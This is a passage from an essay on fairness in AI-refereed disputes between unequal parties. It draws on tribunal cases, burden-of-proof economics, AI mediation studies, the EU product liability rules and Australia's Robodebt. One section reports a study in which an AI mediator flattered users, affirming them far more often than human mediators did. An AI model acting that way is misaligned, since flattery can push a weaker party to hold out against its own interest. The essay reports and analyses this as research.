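The Yugoslavia tribunal set a more precise rule in the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian Muslim commander charged with crimes around Srebrenica. The prosecution had called 50 witnesses over 100 days of testimony. The trial judges allowed the defence 30 witnesses and nine weeks, about 27 days by the defence's calculation, and barred several subjects they thought the prosecution's evidence had already covered. On appeal, the ICTY (2005) reversed the order because the allocation was "not remotely proportional".

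The appeal judges asked whether the defence's time was reasonably proportional to the prosecution's and whether it was enough in absolute terms to present the defence. The second condition matters because a proportional share of a very short hearing may still be too little. The judges did not require equal numbers, because a prosecutor has to prove every element of a crime, while a defendant may need only to find weaknesses in the prosecution's case, which can take less time. In a later case, the tribunal said that dividing time by a "purely arithmetical calculation" might be an abuse of the judges' discretion.

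Dividing time by need gives parties a reason to exaggerate their needs, and a capable AI agent makes this easy. A company whose model raises twenty defences could claim to need ten times as long as a customer with one complaint. A referee can reduce this problem by allocating time according to what each side has to prove or answer, regardless of the length of its filings. If the company insists on twenty defences, the referee has a reason to give the customer more time to answer them.

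### Criminal procedure as a handicap on the state

Criminal procedure goes further than equality of arms by deliberately making it harder for the prosecution to win. Under the presumption of innocence, a defendant who proves nothing must be acquitted unless the prosecution proves its case beyond reasonable doubt. The prosecution can therefore lose even when its account is probably true. It must also give the defence the important evidence it holds, including evidence that helps the defendant, who has no general duty to help the prosecution in return.

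One reason for these rules is that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. To see how such a view affects the standard of proof, let p be the probability that the defendant is guilty, C the cost of convicting an innocent person and A the cost of acquitting a guilty one. Convicting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and acquitting has an expected cost of pA. Convicting is the less costly choice only if

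p > C / (C + A)

If C is ten times A, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50 per cent, which matches the usual civil standard that a claim must be more likely true than not. Courts do not normally define reasonable doubt as a percentage, but the calculation shows why an unequal rule is justified when one error is worse than the other.

The other reason is the state's power. It has police, laboratories and public money, and it usually controls the evidence. At the Tadić appeal hearing (ICTY 1999, transcript), defence counsel argued that equality of arms exists to give the defence means equal to those of a prosecution with "all the advantages of the State on its side". The judges accepted that the two sides must be equal before the court, but not that they must have equal means.

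The argument from the harm of error applies to only some civil disputes. Wrongly losing 900 euros hurts the phone customer more than it hurts the company, but the harm is not comparable to prison. The argument is stronger when a person could lose a home, a job or a disability benefit. Applying the criminal standard to ordinary bills would produce many wrong decisions. Suppose that in each of 100 disputes the evidence makes it 80 per cent likely that the company sent its warning, and the bill depends on nothing else. If the company had to show a likelihood of 91 per cent, it would lose all 100, although it was right in about 80. Under the usual civil standard it would win all 100, although it was wrong in about 20.

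The argument from the state's power carries over better, especially where one side holds the evidence. The phone company controls its log much as the police control a case file, so there is a similar reason to make it disclose the log. Disclosure also helps the referee find the right answer, whereas a higher standard of proof only changes which side bears the errors.

Criminal law also avoids measuring anyone's strength. The prosecution bears the burden of proof because of its role, and a billionaire defendant benefits as much as a poor one. Civil roles are a worse guide to who is weaker. McDonald's was the claimant against Steel and Morris, while the phone customer could be the claimant, asking for a refund, or the defendant, refusing to pay.

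### Is weaker AI a substantial disadvantage?

None of these judgments involved AI, so they apply to the phone dispute only by analogy. Under the factors in Steel and Morris, a customer with a cheap agent would probably not be at a substantial disadvantage. The sum is modest, and the dispute depends mostly on one clause and one log. The customer also has an agent throughout, while the two campaigners had only occasional help. If a company may hire better lawyers than its opponent, it may presumably use a better model too.

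But a gap in AI quality can matter a great deal when a case is close. In Suttle and Lillis's tests, the weakest advocate won as few as one in ten trials against the strongest, and it would be hard to deny that this is a substantial disadvantage.

The size of the effect also depends on the referee, because some models are much easier to sway than others. Under the reasoning in Tadić, a referee is not responsible for the price of the parties' agents, because it does not control that price. But whoever sets up an AI referee controls which model judges the case, so choosing a model known to be easily swayed, when a more resistant one is available, is harder to defend than the gap between the agents.

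It is not clear whether AI will widen or narrow such gaps. CMS suggested in 2020 that AI could replace large teams of lawyers in labour-intensive tasks such as reviewing documents, which would help a party that cannot afford a team. In 2026, Sharp and colleagues saw the same possibility but also warned of new inequalities between the AI agents themselves.

A difference in quality is most likely to put a party at a substantial disadvantage when it stops that party from presenting or answering a case. If the company's agent can search the message log and the customer's agent cannot, the dispute resembles Dombo Beheer, because only one side can use the decisive evidence. Access to the log would help the customer much more than a better model would. If the company instead files thousands of pages that the customer's agent cannot process, the dispute is closer to Steel and Morris. The referee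 could then give the customer a more capable agent, or limit how much the company may file, which would simplify the procedure as the court suggested in Airey.

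## Helping the weaker party to put its case

A referee that lends the customer a better agent gives a lot of help. Courts usually begin with less, such as explaining the procedure, asking about missing facts, reading a clumsy claim generously or pointing out a law that a party has overlooked. Each step brings the judge closer to doing a lawyer's work for one side.

Judges often face this problem, since roughly 76 per cent of American state civil trials involve at least one party without a lawyer, according to the Proof Over Precedent podcast episode *The Promise and Pitfalls of Active Judging*. Legal scholars use the term "active judging" for when judges leave their traditional passive role to help such people.

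The American Bar Association publishes a model code of conduct that states can adopt for their judges. In 2007 it added a comment to Rule 2.2, the rule on impartiality, that allows judges to make "reasonable accommodations" so that people without lawyers can have their cases fairly heard. By 2018, 34 states and the District of Columbia had adopted some version of the comment, according to the Washington State Register's *WSR 22-01-102* (2022). Washington's own version, in the Environmental and Land Use Hearings Office's *Code of Judicial Conduct, Canon 2, Rules 2.2 and 2.6* (2024), adds that the help must not give anyone "an unfair advantage" and that judges need not offer any particular kind. A judge can therefore help a party and remain impartial, but must decide when help becomes an unfair advantage.

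### Explaining the procedure and asking for facts

Plain language is the mildest form of help. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal writes all its information at a sixth-grade reading level and checks it with a readability tool, according to *Applying the Canadian Judicial Council's Statement of Principles on Self-Represented Litigants*, the Action Committee's guidance for Canadian courts during the pandemic. Both parties can read the same text, so the stronger one loses only the advantage of its opponent's confusion. The text would favour one side only if it coached that side, for example by telling customers what to write to win.

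A referee can go further and ask for missing facts, because a single question can decide a case. Michael Turner, a father in South Carolina, owed $5,728.76 in child support. At a short hearing in 2008, the judge asked whether he had anything to say. Turner described his drug addiction, a broken back and an application for disability benefits. The judge sentenced him to twelve months in jail for contempt of court. Under state law, a parent who cannot pay is not in contempt, but the judge never asked Turner whether he could pay and left the line about ability to pay blank on the court's form.

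In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner v. Rogers et al* (2011), five of the nine justices held that the hearing had violated his constitutional right to due process. They did not give every parent in his position a right to a free lawyer. The state could instead use other safeguards:

- tell the parent that ability to pay is the critical issue;
- use a form to collect the relevant financial information;
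- let the parent respond to questions and statements about it at the hearing;
- make an express finding on whether the parent can pay.

The mother, Rebecca Rogers, had no lawyer either, and this mattered to the court. A lawyer for Turner alone could have delayed money that a family needed and made the hearing less fair overall. The justices did not decide what the Constitution requires when the state is collecting the debt and probably has a lawyer, or when a case is unusually complex. A phone company with lawyers is more like the state than like Rogers, so the reasoning against a free advocate is weaker in the phone dispute.

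The four safeguards would suit that dispute well. The referee would tell both sides that the warning message is the critical issue, ask the company for its log, let the customer respond to it, and state in the ruling whether the warning went out. Washington's guidance adds that, to question the parties fairly, judges can explain at the start that asking a question does not indicate a view, take the issues one by one, and move back and forth between the two sides on each.

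A question stops being neutral when the referee is looking for a particular answer. The referee should ask "Did you get a message before the charges built up?" rather than "You never saw a warning, did you?", because an agreeable AI agent may well go along with the answer the second question suggests. The referee must also be willing to ask questions whose answers could hurt the party it is helping, since the log may show that the company did send the warning.

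### Reading a claim generously and raising the law

People without lawyers often describe what they want without using its legal name. Colorado Lawyer's *Judicial Officers and Self-Represented Litigants* gives the example of someone who tells the court they are "not ready", which a judge may treat as a formal request to postpone the hearing. Similarly, if the phone customer writes that nobody mentioned these prices, the referee could read this as a complaint that the warning never came. It should tell both parties how it has read the claim, so that the customer can correct any misreading and the company can respond. It should not add facts that the customer has not stated, or a demand for compensation that nothing in the complaint suggests.

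Judges in Canada may also provide information about the law and the evidence it requires, according to the Canadian Judicial Council's 2006 Statement of Principles, which the Action Committee quotes. Before a person without a lawyer makes a critical choice, the judge may explain what the law implies for the case.

In the Turner case, the court itself relied on a point that a party had missed. Turner had argued only that he was entitled to a lawyer. The federal government, which was not a party, suggested that the hearing was unfair because it lacked other safeguards, and the majority decided the case on that ground. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that neither party had raised it.

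His objection has some force, because a party that prepares for one argument may lose on another. But the rules are part of the merits, so a referee that notices a decisive rule and keeps silent lets the customer lose for not knowing it. It is fairer to name the rule openly and hear both sides on it. The referee becomes an advocate if it then chooses the customer's strategy, ranks the customer's arguments or drafts replies to the company.

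### Missed deadlines and broken rules

Forgiving a mistake is harder to justify than preventing one, because the other side may already have benefited from it. Valentin Pintea, who represented himself in a lawsuit in Alberta, missed two case management conferences that he had been ordered to attend. The judge found him in contempt, struck out his claim and ordered him to pay $83,000 in costs, according to *Pintea v. Johns, 2017 SCC 23* (2017), a summary by NSRLP, a Canadian group that supports people without lawyers.

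In *Pintea v. Johns* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously restored Pintea's claim and cancelled the costs awarded against him. Contempt required proof beyond reasonable doubt that he actually knew about the orders to attend, and the lower-court judge had not considered this for two of the three orders. The Supreme Court then endorsed the 2006 Statement of Principles in a single sentence. Canadian courts therefore have its authority for helping people without lawyers, but Pintea himself won under a contempt rule that would also have protected someone with a lawyer.

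The British courts were stricter with Mark Barton, who sued his former law firm, Wright Hassall, without a lawyer. On the last day before his claim form expired, he emailed it to the firm's solicitors. The rules allowed delivery by email only if the recipient had agreed to it, and the solicitors had not. They pointed this out ten days later, when it was too late to start again. The UK Supreme Court ruled against him by three votes to two in *Barton (Appellant) v Wright Hassall LLP (Respondent)* (2018).

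Lord Sumption, for the majority, said that people without lawyers should learn the rules for any step they are about to take, unless those rules are particularly inaccessible or obscure. The Law Gazette reports his view that courts may give such people some leeway in hearings, but that having no lawyer will not usually justify a lower standard of compliance with rules and orders. Accepting the email would also have deprived the firm of a defence it gained when the time limit passed, and the firm's solicitors had no duty to warn Barton of his mistake. Lord Briggs, dissenting with Lady Hale, considered the firm's new defence a windfall. He thought the email had achieved the purpose of the delivery rules, because the firm's solicitors knew that the claim had begun and what it said.

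An AI referee could often avoid choosing between these views. If parties file through its software, the software can immediately alert someone like Barton that email is not valid delivery and show what to do instead. Both sides can get the same automatic check, and a warning before the deadline does not take away a defence that the opponent has already acquired.

### How judges use their freedom to help

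Allowing judges to help the weaker party has not made their help consistent. *Active Judging and Access to Justice* (Carpenter, 2017) studied a court in the District of Columbia and found that judges differed in how they helped people without lawyers, although they drew on the same appellate decisions, the same regulator and each other's advice. The differences came from the judges' views of their proper role, and those views depended partly on which side had to prove its case.

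*Judges in Lawyerless Courts* (Carpenter and Shanahan, 2022) compared hearings in three jurisdictions. One was at the top of a national ranking of efforts to improve access to justice, another was above the median and the third was near it. Judges behaved in much the same way in all three, which suggests that such efforts did little to change what happens in the courtroom. They kept the procedure legally complex, strictly controlled how people presented evidence, and did not offer the explanations and simplification that reformers recommend.

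The designers of an AI referee can make help a fixed part of the procedure, rather than leaving it to each judge's view of the job. The referee would ask every customer with a disputed charge the same questions about warnings. Carpenter's finding about the burden of proof suggests that the questions should also reflect what each side has to prove. However, a flaw in the questions would affect every case, while a human judge's omissions affect only that judge's cases.

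### Whether a mediator answers for an unfair settlement

A mediator cannot impose a result, so it is less clear that it should be held responsible for an unfair one. Two scholars debated this in the *Vermont Law Review* in 1981. At the time, people generally judged mediation a success if the parties were pleased with their agreement and kept to it. Lawrence Susskind, a planning professor at MIT, wrote about environmental disputes, such as those over dams and power stations. His paper, *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem* (Susskind, 1981), argued that this test was too narrow, because a settlement can satisfy all the parties while harming neighbours or future generations who took no part in the mediation.

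He wanted mediators to attend to under-represented groups, to joint gains the parties had missed, and to the long-term effects of a settlement and the precedent it would set. He also supported what he called a mediator with "clout", who is publicly committed to a particular outcome and has the power to move the parties towards it.

Joseph Stulberg, of Baruch College, replied that such a person may be useful but is not a mediator. In *The Theory and Practice of Mediation* (1981), he argued that neutrality gives a mediator a principled basis for acting, while a mediator with clout is unpredictable. Parties will also use a neutral mediator in ways they would not use one who already favours an outcome. In the phone dispute, for example, the customer might tell a neutral mediator the lowest refund they would accept, but would be unwise to tell one who wanted the company to win.

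Stulberg's neutral mediator can help a weaker party without committing to a result. The mediator explains relevant laws, helps the parties obtain data and experts, and rephrases angry demands. For example, if a neighbour wants a "young hoodlum" to keep his stereo off from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., the mediator tells the youth that he may play it every day from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m.

Another of the mediator's tasks works against the weaker party. When a party demands something the other side will never concede, Stulberg expects the mediator to make that party reconsider how much power it really has. Suppose the log shows no warning, but the company offers only 200 of the disputed 900 euros because it knows the customer cannot wait. A neutral mediator would accurately report that the company will not offer more. If the customer then accepts, the mediator has helped the company get a better deal because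 it was able to wait.

Stulberg answers that mediation is voluntary and a party can refuse. That answer is good only if the customer has a practical alternative, such as taking the case to a judge or arbitrator. Susskind's answer also has a drawback, since a mediator who pursues a particular result is in effect a judge without a judge's rules. Stulberg (2012) later compared an intervener who is not neutral to a bully or a philosopher king. A mediator can take a position between these two by refusing to let the customer settle uninformed. It can make sure that both sides have seen the log and tell both what a binding referee would probably decide, without promoting a figure of its own.

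Finding missed joint gains is the part of Susskind's programme that fits best with neutrality, and AI may be good at it. In Hale and Gratch's *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), 164 people played an online seller in a dispute with an angry buyer, played by GPT-4o. Some had no mediator, some had an untrained human and some had a mediator built on GPT-5. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than the humans did and proposed more trade-offs, such as a refund in exchange for removing a bad review. The evidence that this led to larger joint gains was only marginally significant. Larger joint gains can also go mostly to the stronger party.

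### AI help for people without lawyers

The American Arbitration Association reports that cases involving people without lawyers grew by double digits in the first quarter of 2026. Its *Helping Self-Represented Parties Navigate Arbitration More Effectively* (May 2026) announces guiding principles for such cases, plain-language materials, videos, AI tools, extra training for arbitrators and surveys about fairness after each case. Its *Reimagining Fairness* (May 2026) argues that people cannot meaningfully take part in a process they do not understand. Most of the announced measures explain arbitration, the mildest form of help. The association has not yet reported whether the measures change who wins.

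AI can also help a party prepare. Before a mediation, a mediator may meet each party alone to find out what it wants and where it could give way, but many skip this to save time or money. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) describes a system built for these meetings from several GPT-4o modules. One talks to the party, another estimates the party's preferences, a third checks each message before it goes out, and a fourth writes a report for the human mediator.

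In one study, 38 students prepared for a dispute between roommates over chores, noise and guests. Twenty talked to an AI mediator for eight to ten minutes, and 18 talked to a professional human mediator. On a five-point scale, average trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the humans. Confidence in a good outcome for everyone also rose in both groups. The AI estimated the students' preferences more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 against 0.95 for the human mediators. Only the human mediators significantly raised the students' confidence in their own negotiating.

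The AI was also too agreeable. It affirmed the student in about 37 per cent of its messages, against 19 per cent for the humans. After talking to the AI, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (up 0.20 points on average), while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important (down 0.36). A flattering helper could therefore harm a weaker party by encouraging it to hold out when it needs a quick settlement. Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to challenge vague answers and test whether students' hopes were realistic. With 22 new students, affirmation fell to 17 per cent, but the rise in trust was no longer statistically significant.

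The experiment shows that AI can prepare people about as well as a professional can, judging by the students' own reports. It doesn't show that this preparation leads to a better deal, because the students never went on to negotiate. The groups were also small, and GPT-4o is far behind the best models of late 2026.

Access to AI may not help everyone equally. Sullivan, Shack and Henry point out in *Pressing Questions for the Use of AI in ADR* that users need to know how to instruct a model and how to recognise a convincing answer that is wrong. A company's lawyer can do both better than most customers. A helper can reduce this disadvantage by asking the customer simple questions, so that they do not have to write good instructions, and by checking its own legal references. The paper also warns of a two-tier system in which people with money get a human mediator and everyone else gets a standardised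 AI process.

### A separate advocate for the weaker party

The most extensive way to help the weaker party is to give it its own advocate. In a study of 1,700 appeals over unemployment benefits in the District of Columbia, having a representative seemed to help most parties most of the time, and employers had one twice as often as claimants. The study was not randomised, so part of the apparent benefit may be because people with better cases find representatives more easily.

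A referee should not act as the weaker party's advocate. An advocate needs to hear in confidence about the weaknesses in its client's case. Suppose a customer in a dispute with a phone company admits to deleting some of the company's messages without reading them. An advocate would use this to plan the case and might advise a settlement. If the same system also decides the dispute, it has heard damaging evidence that the company knows nothing about, and a cautious customer will say less. On the other hand, a referee that has spent an hour building the customer's argument may find it more convincing than it should.

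The advocate and the referee must have separate memories and instructions, not just separate names, and must not share a private channel. Preferably, they should also run on different models, because two copies of one model may misread the same contract clause in the same way. Bergen and Kraus's system does not meet this standard, since it sends the mediator a report on each party's interests and emotions. That may be acceptable in mediation if the party has agreed to it, because a mediator cannot impose a result, but it would be a serious flaw if the report went to a judge.

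If the customer has a separate advocate, the referee no longer has to decide how much to help. The advocate can openly take the customer's side, choose the best argument and draft the replies, while the referee asks both parties the same neutral questions.

If the customer gets a free advocate, the company will probably buy a better one. Suttle and Lillis's results suggest that in a close case a competent free advocate would not give the customer an even chance against the best one. But a customer's first advocate should help more than any later upgrade, because it asks for the log, meets the deadlines and answers the company's main point. The company then gains much less from its extra spending than it did against a customer who would have missed the log.

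The service would have to keep replacing the free advocate as models improve, or the customer would fall behind again. It would also have to limit how much each side can file, or the company could outwork a free advocate that has a small computing budget, as McDonald's outworked Steel and Morris.

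## Placing the burden of proof and the duty to disclose

A free advocate can tell the phone customer to ask for the company's message log, but the company may not produce it. The referee then has to decide what to infer from the missing log, and which party loses if the question remains unresolved.

### What silence implies

Suppose the referee starts with no view on whether the warning went out, so each side has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Only a party that is right can have a decisive record in its favour, and a party that has one will produce it. The company logs its messages automatically, so if it sent the warning, it has a 90 per cent chance of being able to prove it. A customer who is right has only a 20 per cent chance of having proof, perhaps from an app that recorded every incoming message.

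Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a silent party is right. If q is the probability that a party in the right would have proof, then

P(right | silent) = 0.5(1 − q) / [0.5(1 − q) + 0.5] = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

For the company, q is 0.9 and the result is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9 per cent, so its silence raises the referee's belief against it from 50 to about 91 per cent. For the customer, q is 0.2 and the result is 0.8 / 1.8, or about 44 per cent, so silence raises the belief against the customer only to about 56 per cent. The referee has applied the same rule to both parties, but the company will almost certainly lose if it doesn't produce its record, while silence only slightly weakens the customer's case.

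Those figures treat each party's silence separately. To see what happens when both are silent, consider 100 such disputes, with each side right in 50. The company proves its case in 45 and the customer in 10, which leaves 45 disputes without proof. The customer is right in 40 of these and the company in five. The referee therefore decides five disputes wrongly if the company bears the burden of proof, and 40 if the customer bears it.

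This result depends on the company having a 90 per cent chance of holding the proof. If it deletes its logs after 30 days and the customer complains after six months, its silence means little, so the referee should first ask how long it keeps records. But a company could then benefit from deleting logs early. The referee can prevent this by asking what the company would hold if it had kept records as it was supposed to.

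### When interested parties reveal everything

Sometimes a referee can get the log without ordering anyone to produce it. Suppose the log shows what share of the 900 euros the customer ran up after a warning, and everyone knows the company has the log. If the company is silent, the referee might assume a share of one half. Any company whose log shows more than half would then do better to produce it. Only companies with less than half would stay silent, so the referee would lower its estimate to a quarter, and companies with more than a quarter would produce their logs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a company whose log shows a share of zero stays silent.

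*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) analyzes when a decision maker can rely on parties who provide verifiable information. If the decision maker understands their motives and knows which facts matter, it may not need a second party to compete with the first. If it is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, but can make up for these weaknesses when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

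A language model that weighs only the text it is given is naive in this sense, because it never considers records, such as logs, that nobody filed. Its designers could make it list, for each disputed point, the records that would settle it and who would normally hold them.

Unravelling also fails when a silent party may have nothing to show. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) models an arbitrator who sets the compensation that one party owes another. The arbitrator can verify what the parties submit but not how much they know, so the best decision rule depends on how well informed each party is likely to be.

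Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give a formula for this kind of inference. In simplified notation, the referee's belief after a party's silence is

w × (belief before the silence) + (1 − w) × (average belief that the hidden evidence would have produced)

where w is the probability that the silent party had no evidence. The better a party's access to evidence, the smaller w is, and the more its silence counts against it.

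A referee could also draw the wrong conclusion when a party without an advocate stays silent. In the model in *Disclosure and Legal Advice* (Che and Severinov, 2017), parties with no evidence may pay for a lawyer to signal that they have nothing to hide. The judge may then regard a party without a lawyer as less reliable and assume that it is withholding something. This inference makes sense only if the party could have afforded a lawyer. A phone customer who sends nothing and has only a cheap agent may be poor, so an AI referee should not treat the quality of a party's agent as evidence that the party is hiding something.

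### Who should bear the burden

Rules about the burden of proof also affect what the parties do before the decision. *Disclosure of evidence and resolution of disputes* (Sobel 2009), a chapter first published in 1985, models two parties who each know the strength of their own claim. Proving a claim costs money, and the parties can withhold proof but not fake it. The judge rules for the party with the better expected claim. There are typically two stable patterns, one in which both parties have some chance of winning without proof and one in which one of them wins only by proving its claim. A burden rule selects between these patterns, but Sobel's comparison of their benefits was inconclusive, so the model gives no general reason to put the burden on the stronger party.

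In *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, Demougin and Fluet (2007) reached a firmer answer by asking which rule best encourages people to avoid causing harm. In their example, a patient sues a doctor who may have been careless. Each side has a basic file and may also have a second file with more evidence, and neither can forge anything. The question is who should win when neither side produces a second file.

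When a file is missing, the referee's inference should depend on which party was more likely to have it. Demougin and Fluet give a numerical example in which a doctor's basic file makes carelessness about 1.7 times as likely as care if neither side produces a second file and both were equally likely to have it. If the doctor has the second file with probability 0.8 and the patient with probability 0.6, the ratio rises to about 3. If these probabilities are reversed, it falls to about 0.95, and the patient loses on the same basic file. With a weaker basic file, the ratio is 0.9 under equal access and about 1.2 when the doctor has better access, so the patient wins only when the doctor has better access. The standard of proof is "more likely than not" in every case. The burden tends to fall on the better-informed party because its silence is stronger evidence against it.

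Demougin and Fluet also ask courts to start from even odds and to ignore how often people like the defendant are at fault. They give the example of a concert at which 600 of 1,000 people got in without paying. A court should not hold a randomly chosen member of the audience liable just because there is a 60 per cent chance that this person didn't pay. An AI referee may have learned many such statistics in training, for example that most customers who dispute a bill are wrong, and it would have to ignore them too.

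Even a well-designed standard of proof can lead to a bad outcome if everyone expects one. Suppose the phone customer has only the bill and a statement that no warning came. If referees usually rule for the customer on this evidence unless the company answers, a company whose log shows a warning will produce it, so silence justifies a ruling against the company. If referees usually find this evidence insufficient, the company has no reason to spend money on an answer, so its silence means little, and customers stop bringing such claims. Demougin and Fluet show that both patterns can sustain themselves, and that a rule putting the burden on the company can move everyone to the first, which is better. A judge can achieve the same by saying during the case how they will rule if no more evidence arrives. An AI referee could do this in every case, telling the company at the start that it will find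 for the customer unless the log shows a warning.

The cost of proof also matters. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2016) models two opposed parties who both know the right answer but must pay to prove it. To apply the model to the phone bill, suppose the correct refund is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 900 euros, and that proof costs the company 20 euros and the customer 300. If neither party proves anything, the referee awards its best estimate.

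In equilibrium, that award is 880 euros. The company produces proof whenever the correct refund is below 860 euros, because proof then saves it more than the 20 euros it costs. Silence therefore means the correct refund is between 860 and 900 euros, a range whose midpoint is 880. The customer never has to pay for proof, and the award is never wrong by more than 20 euros. If the referee refused to hear the company, the customer would prove only claims above 600 euros. Silence would then lead to an award of 300 euros, which could be wrong by as much as 300. The burden should therefore fall on whoever can prove the point cheaply, which here is also the stronger party.

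Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that when a dispute is about one party's conduct, placing the burden on the other party gives that party the strongest incentive to behave well. In the phone case, this would put the burden on the customer, because the dispute is about what the company did. But a customer who cannot see the log has little evidence to produce, so the threat of a claim would give the company little reason to send warnings. Sanchirico's argument is stronger where the person harmed can gather evidence, for instance by photographing a flooded flat.

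### Letting the parties argue or investigating

A referee might avoid the problem by looking for the evidence itself, but in the model of Shin (1998), *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, hearing two opposed parties is strictly better, assuming that an investigating arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. As Emons and Fluet describe the model, the arbitrator must choose between two outcomes, and the parties can present evidence at no cost but sometimes have none. An arbitrator who hears the parties can place the burden of proof effectively and so learn something even when neither side proves its case.

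The 100 phone disputes show how this can happen. The parties' chances of having proof, 0.9 and 0.2, average 0.55. An investigator who finds the decisive record 55 per cent of the time, whichever side it favours, has to guess in the other 45 disputes and gets 22 or 23 of them wrong. A referee that hears both parties and puts the burden on the company gets only five wrong. The investigator would have to find the record 90 per cent of the time to do as well. In this example the advantage comes entirely from the inequality. If each party had a 55 per cent chance of having proof, hearing them would work no better than investigating. Shin (1996), an earlier draft with the same title, likewise traces the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in one party's information is worth more than the last.

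An AI referee with direct access to the company's log would be much better informed than Shin's arbitrator, so Shin's result is not a reason to deny it that access. The result is an argument only against a referee that searches on its own with poor tools and ignores what the parties' silence implies.

Shin's result can also fail when evidence is expensive to present. Kartik and colleagues show that adding a second party can then leave the decision maker worse off, even if the parties' interests are opposed. A party deciding whether to pay for disclosure expects the other side's evidence to move the referee towards the truth anyway, so it gains less from disclosing and discloses less. The effect reverses when hiding evidence costs money, for example because of fines. The party then expects the other side's evidence to undo some of what it gains by hiding, so it discloses more. As an example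 of such a fine, Honda had to pay $70 million in 2015 after failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims to the American road safety regulator. A referee that wants to benefit from hearing both sides should therefore keep filing costs low and make it expensive to hide evidence.

The costs also affect the parties unequally. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that the adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost, but can produce large inequalities because each side's wealth limits what it can investigate. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither procedure is always better. The parties know more, but an ideal investigator is neutral. In their model, the adversarial procedure compares the most favourable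 evidence from each side, and the inquisitorial procedure averages the evidence collected.

### Forged evidence and floods of documents

In most of these models, a party can hide evidence but not invent it. Generative AI weakens that assumption, because a customer can convincingly fake a screenshot and a company can do the same with a log. If forgery takes no effort, a record proves nothing, and the company's failure to produce one no longer shows that it has none.

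A referee can still use evidence that is easier for an honest party to produce than for a dishonest one. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, builds a system of penalties on this difference, basing them on evidence that is easier or harder to produce depending on how the party behaved. A company that sent the warning can easily get a delivery record from the network that carried it, while a company that sent nothing would also have to corrupt the network's records. The referee should prefer records held by someone with no stake in the dispute, and ask for the original file instead of a picture of it.

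A party can also hide a fact by disclosing too much. In the models, the referee understands a disclosure as soon as it arrives, but the company could hand over two million lines of raw log and leave the customer to find the relevant one. This is less of a problem if the customer has an AI agent that can search the file. Otherwise, the referee should make the company identify the line and explain its codes, and can treat the company as having disclosed nothing until it does.

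### The European rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) combines a duty to disclose with changes to the burden of proof. It covers compensation for damage caused by defective products, including software and AI systems. It would apply if the customer's phone caught fire and burned the flat, but it does not cover a disputed phone bill.

The claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* notes that this has been hard in practice because manufacturers usually know far more about their products than injured people do. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. A manufacturer that shows it needs evidence from the claimant can make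 a similar request. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It may also require a party to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable way, which addresses the problem of raw logs.

Article 10 then lets the court presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove. The court must presume that the product was defective if any one of these conditions holds:

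- the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose;
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred;
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but still has excessive difficulty proving them after disclosure, especially because of technical or scientific complexity. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

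The presumption after a failure to disclose is the legal version of the 91 per cent inference. It is safer than an inference from silence alone, because the court has first ordered the manufacturer to produce the evidence and given it a chance to do so. The directive's presumptions also depend on the evidence or the product, not on which party is richer, so a small manufacturer faces the same presumptions as a large one.

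Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date the European Union fixed in a recent correction to the text. In June 2026, only about a third of member states had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Claims about older products remain under the previous rules, so the new presumptions will reach most courts gradually.

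### Robodebt

Australia did the opposite in a welfare programme that became known as Robodebt. From 2015, the government compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with income figures from the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax figures covered a whole year, so the system divided them into equal fortnightly amounts.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads her annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits. The system calculates a debt even though she reported her income correctly.

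The government asked people to explain such differences, often with payslips or bank statements from several years earlier. If they did not respond or had lost the records, it could use the average to calculate what they owed. Before Robodebt, officials had often obtained payroll records from employers, which they had legal power to demand. Automation removed much of that work, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

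In terms of the earlier example, the government put the burden on the party with the small q. A person's failure to find a payslip from 2011 was almost no evidence of whether they had been overpaid, while the government could have asked the employer. The annual average was also poor evidence, because casual and seasonal workers often have uneven incomes.

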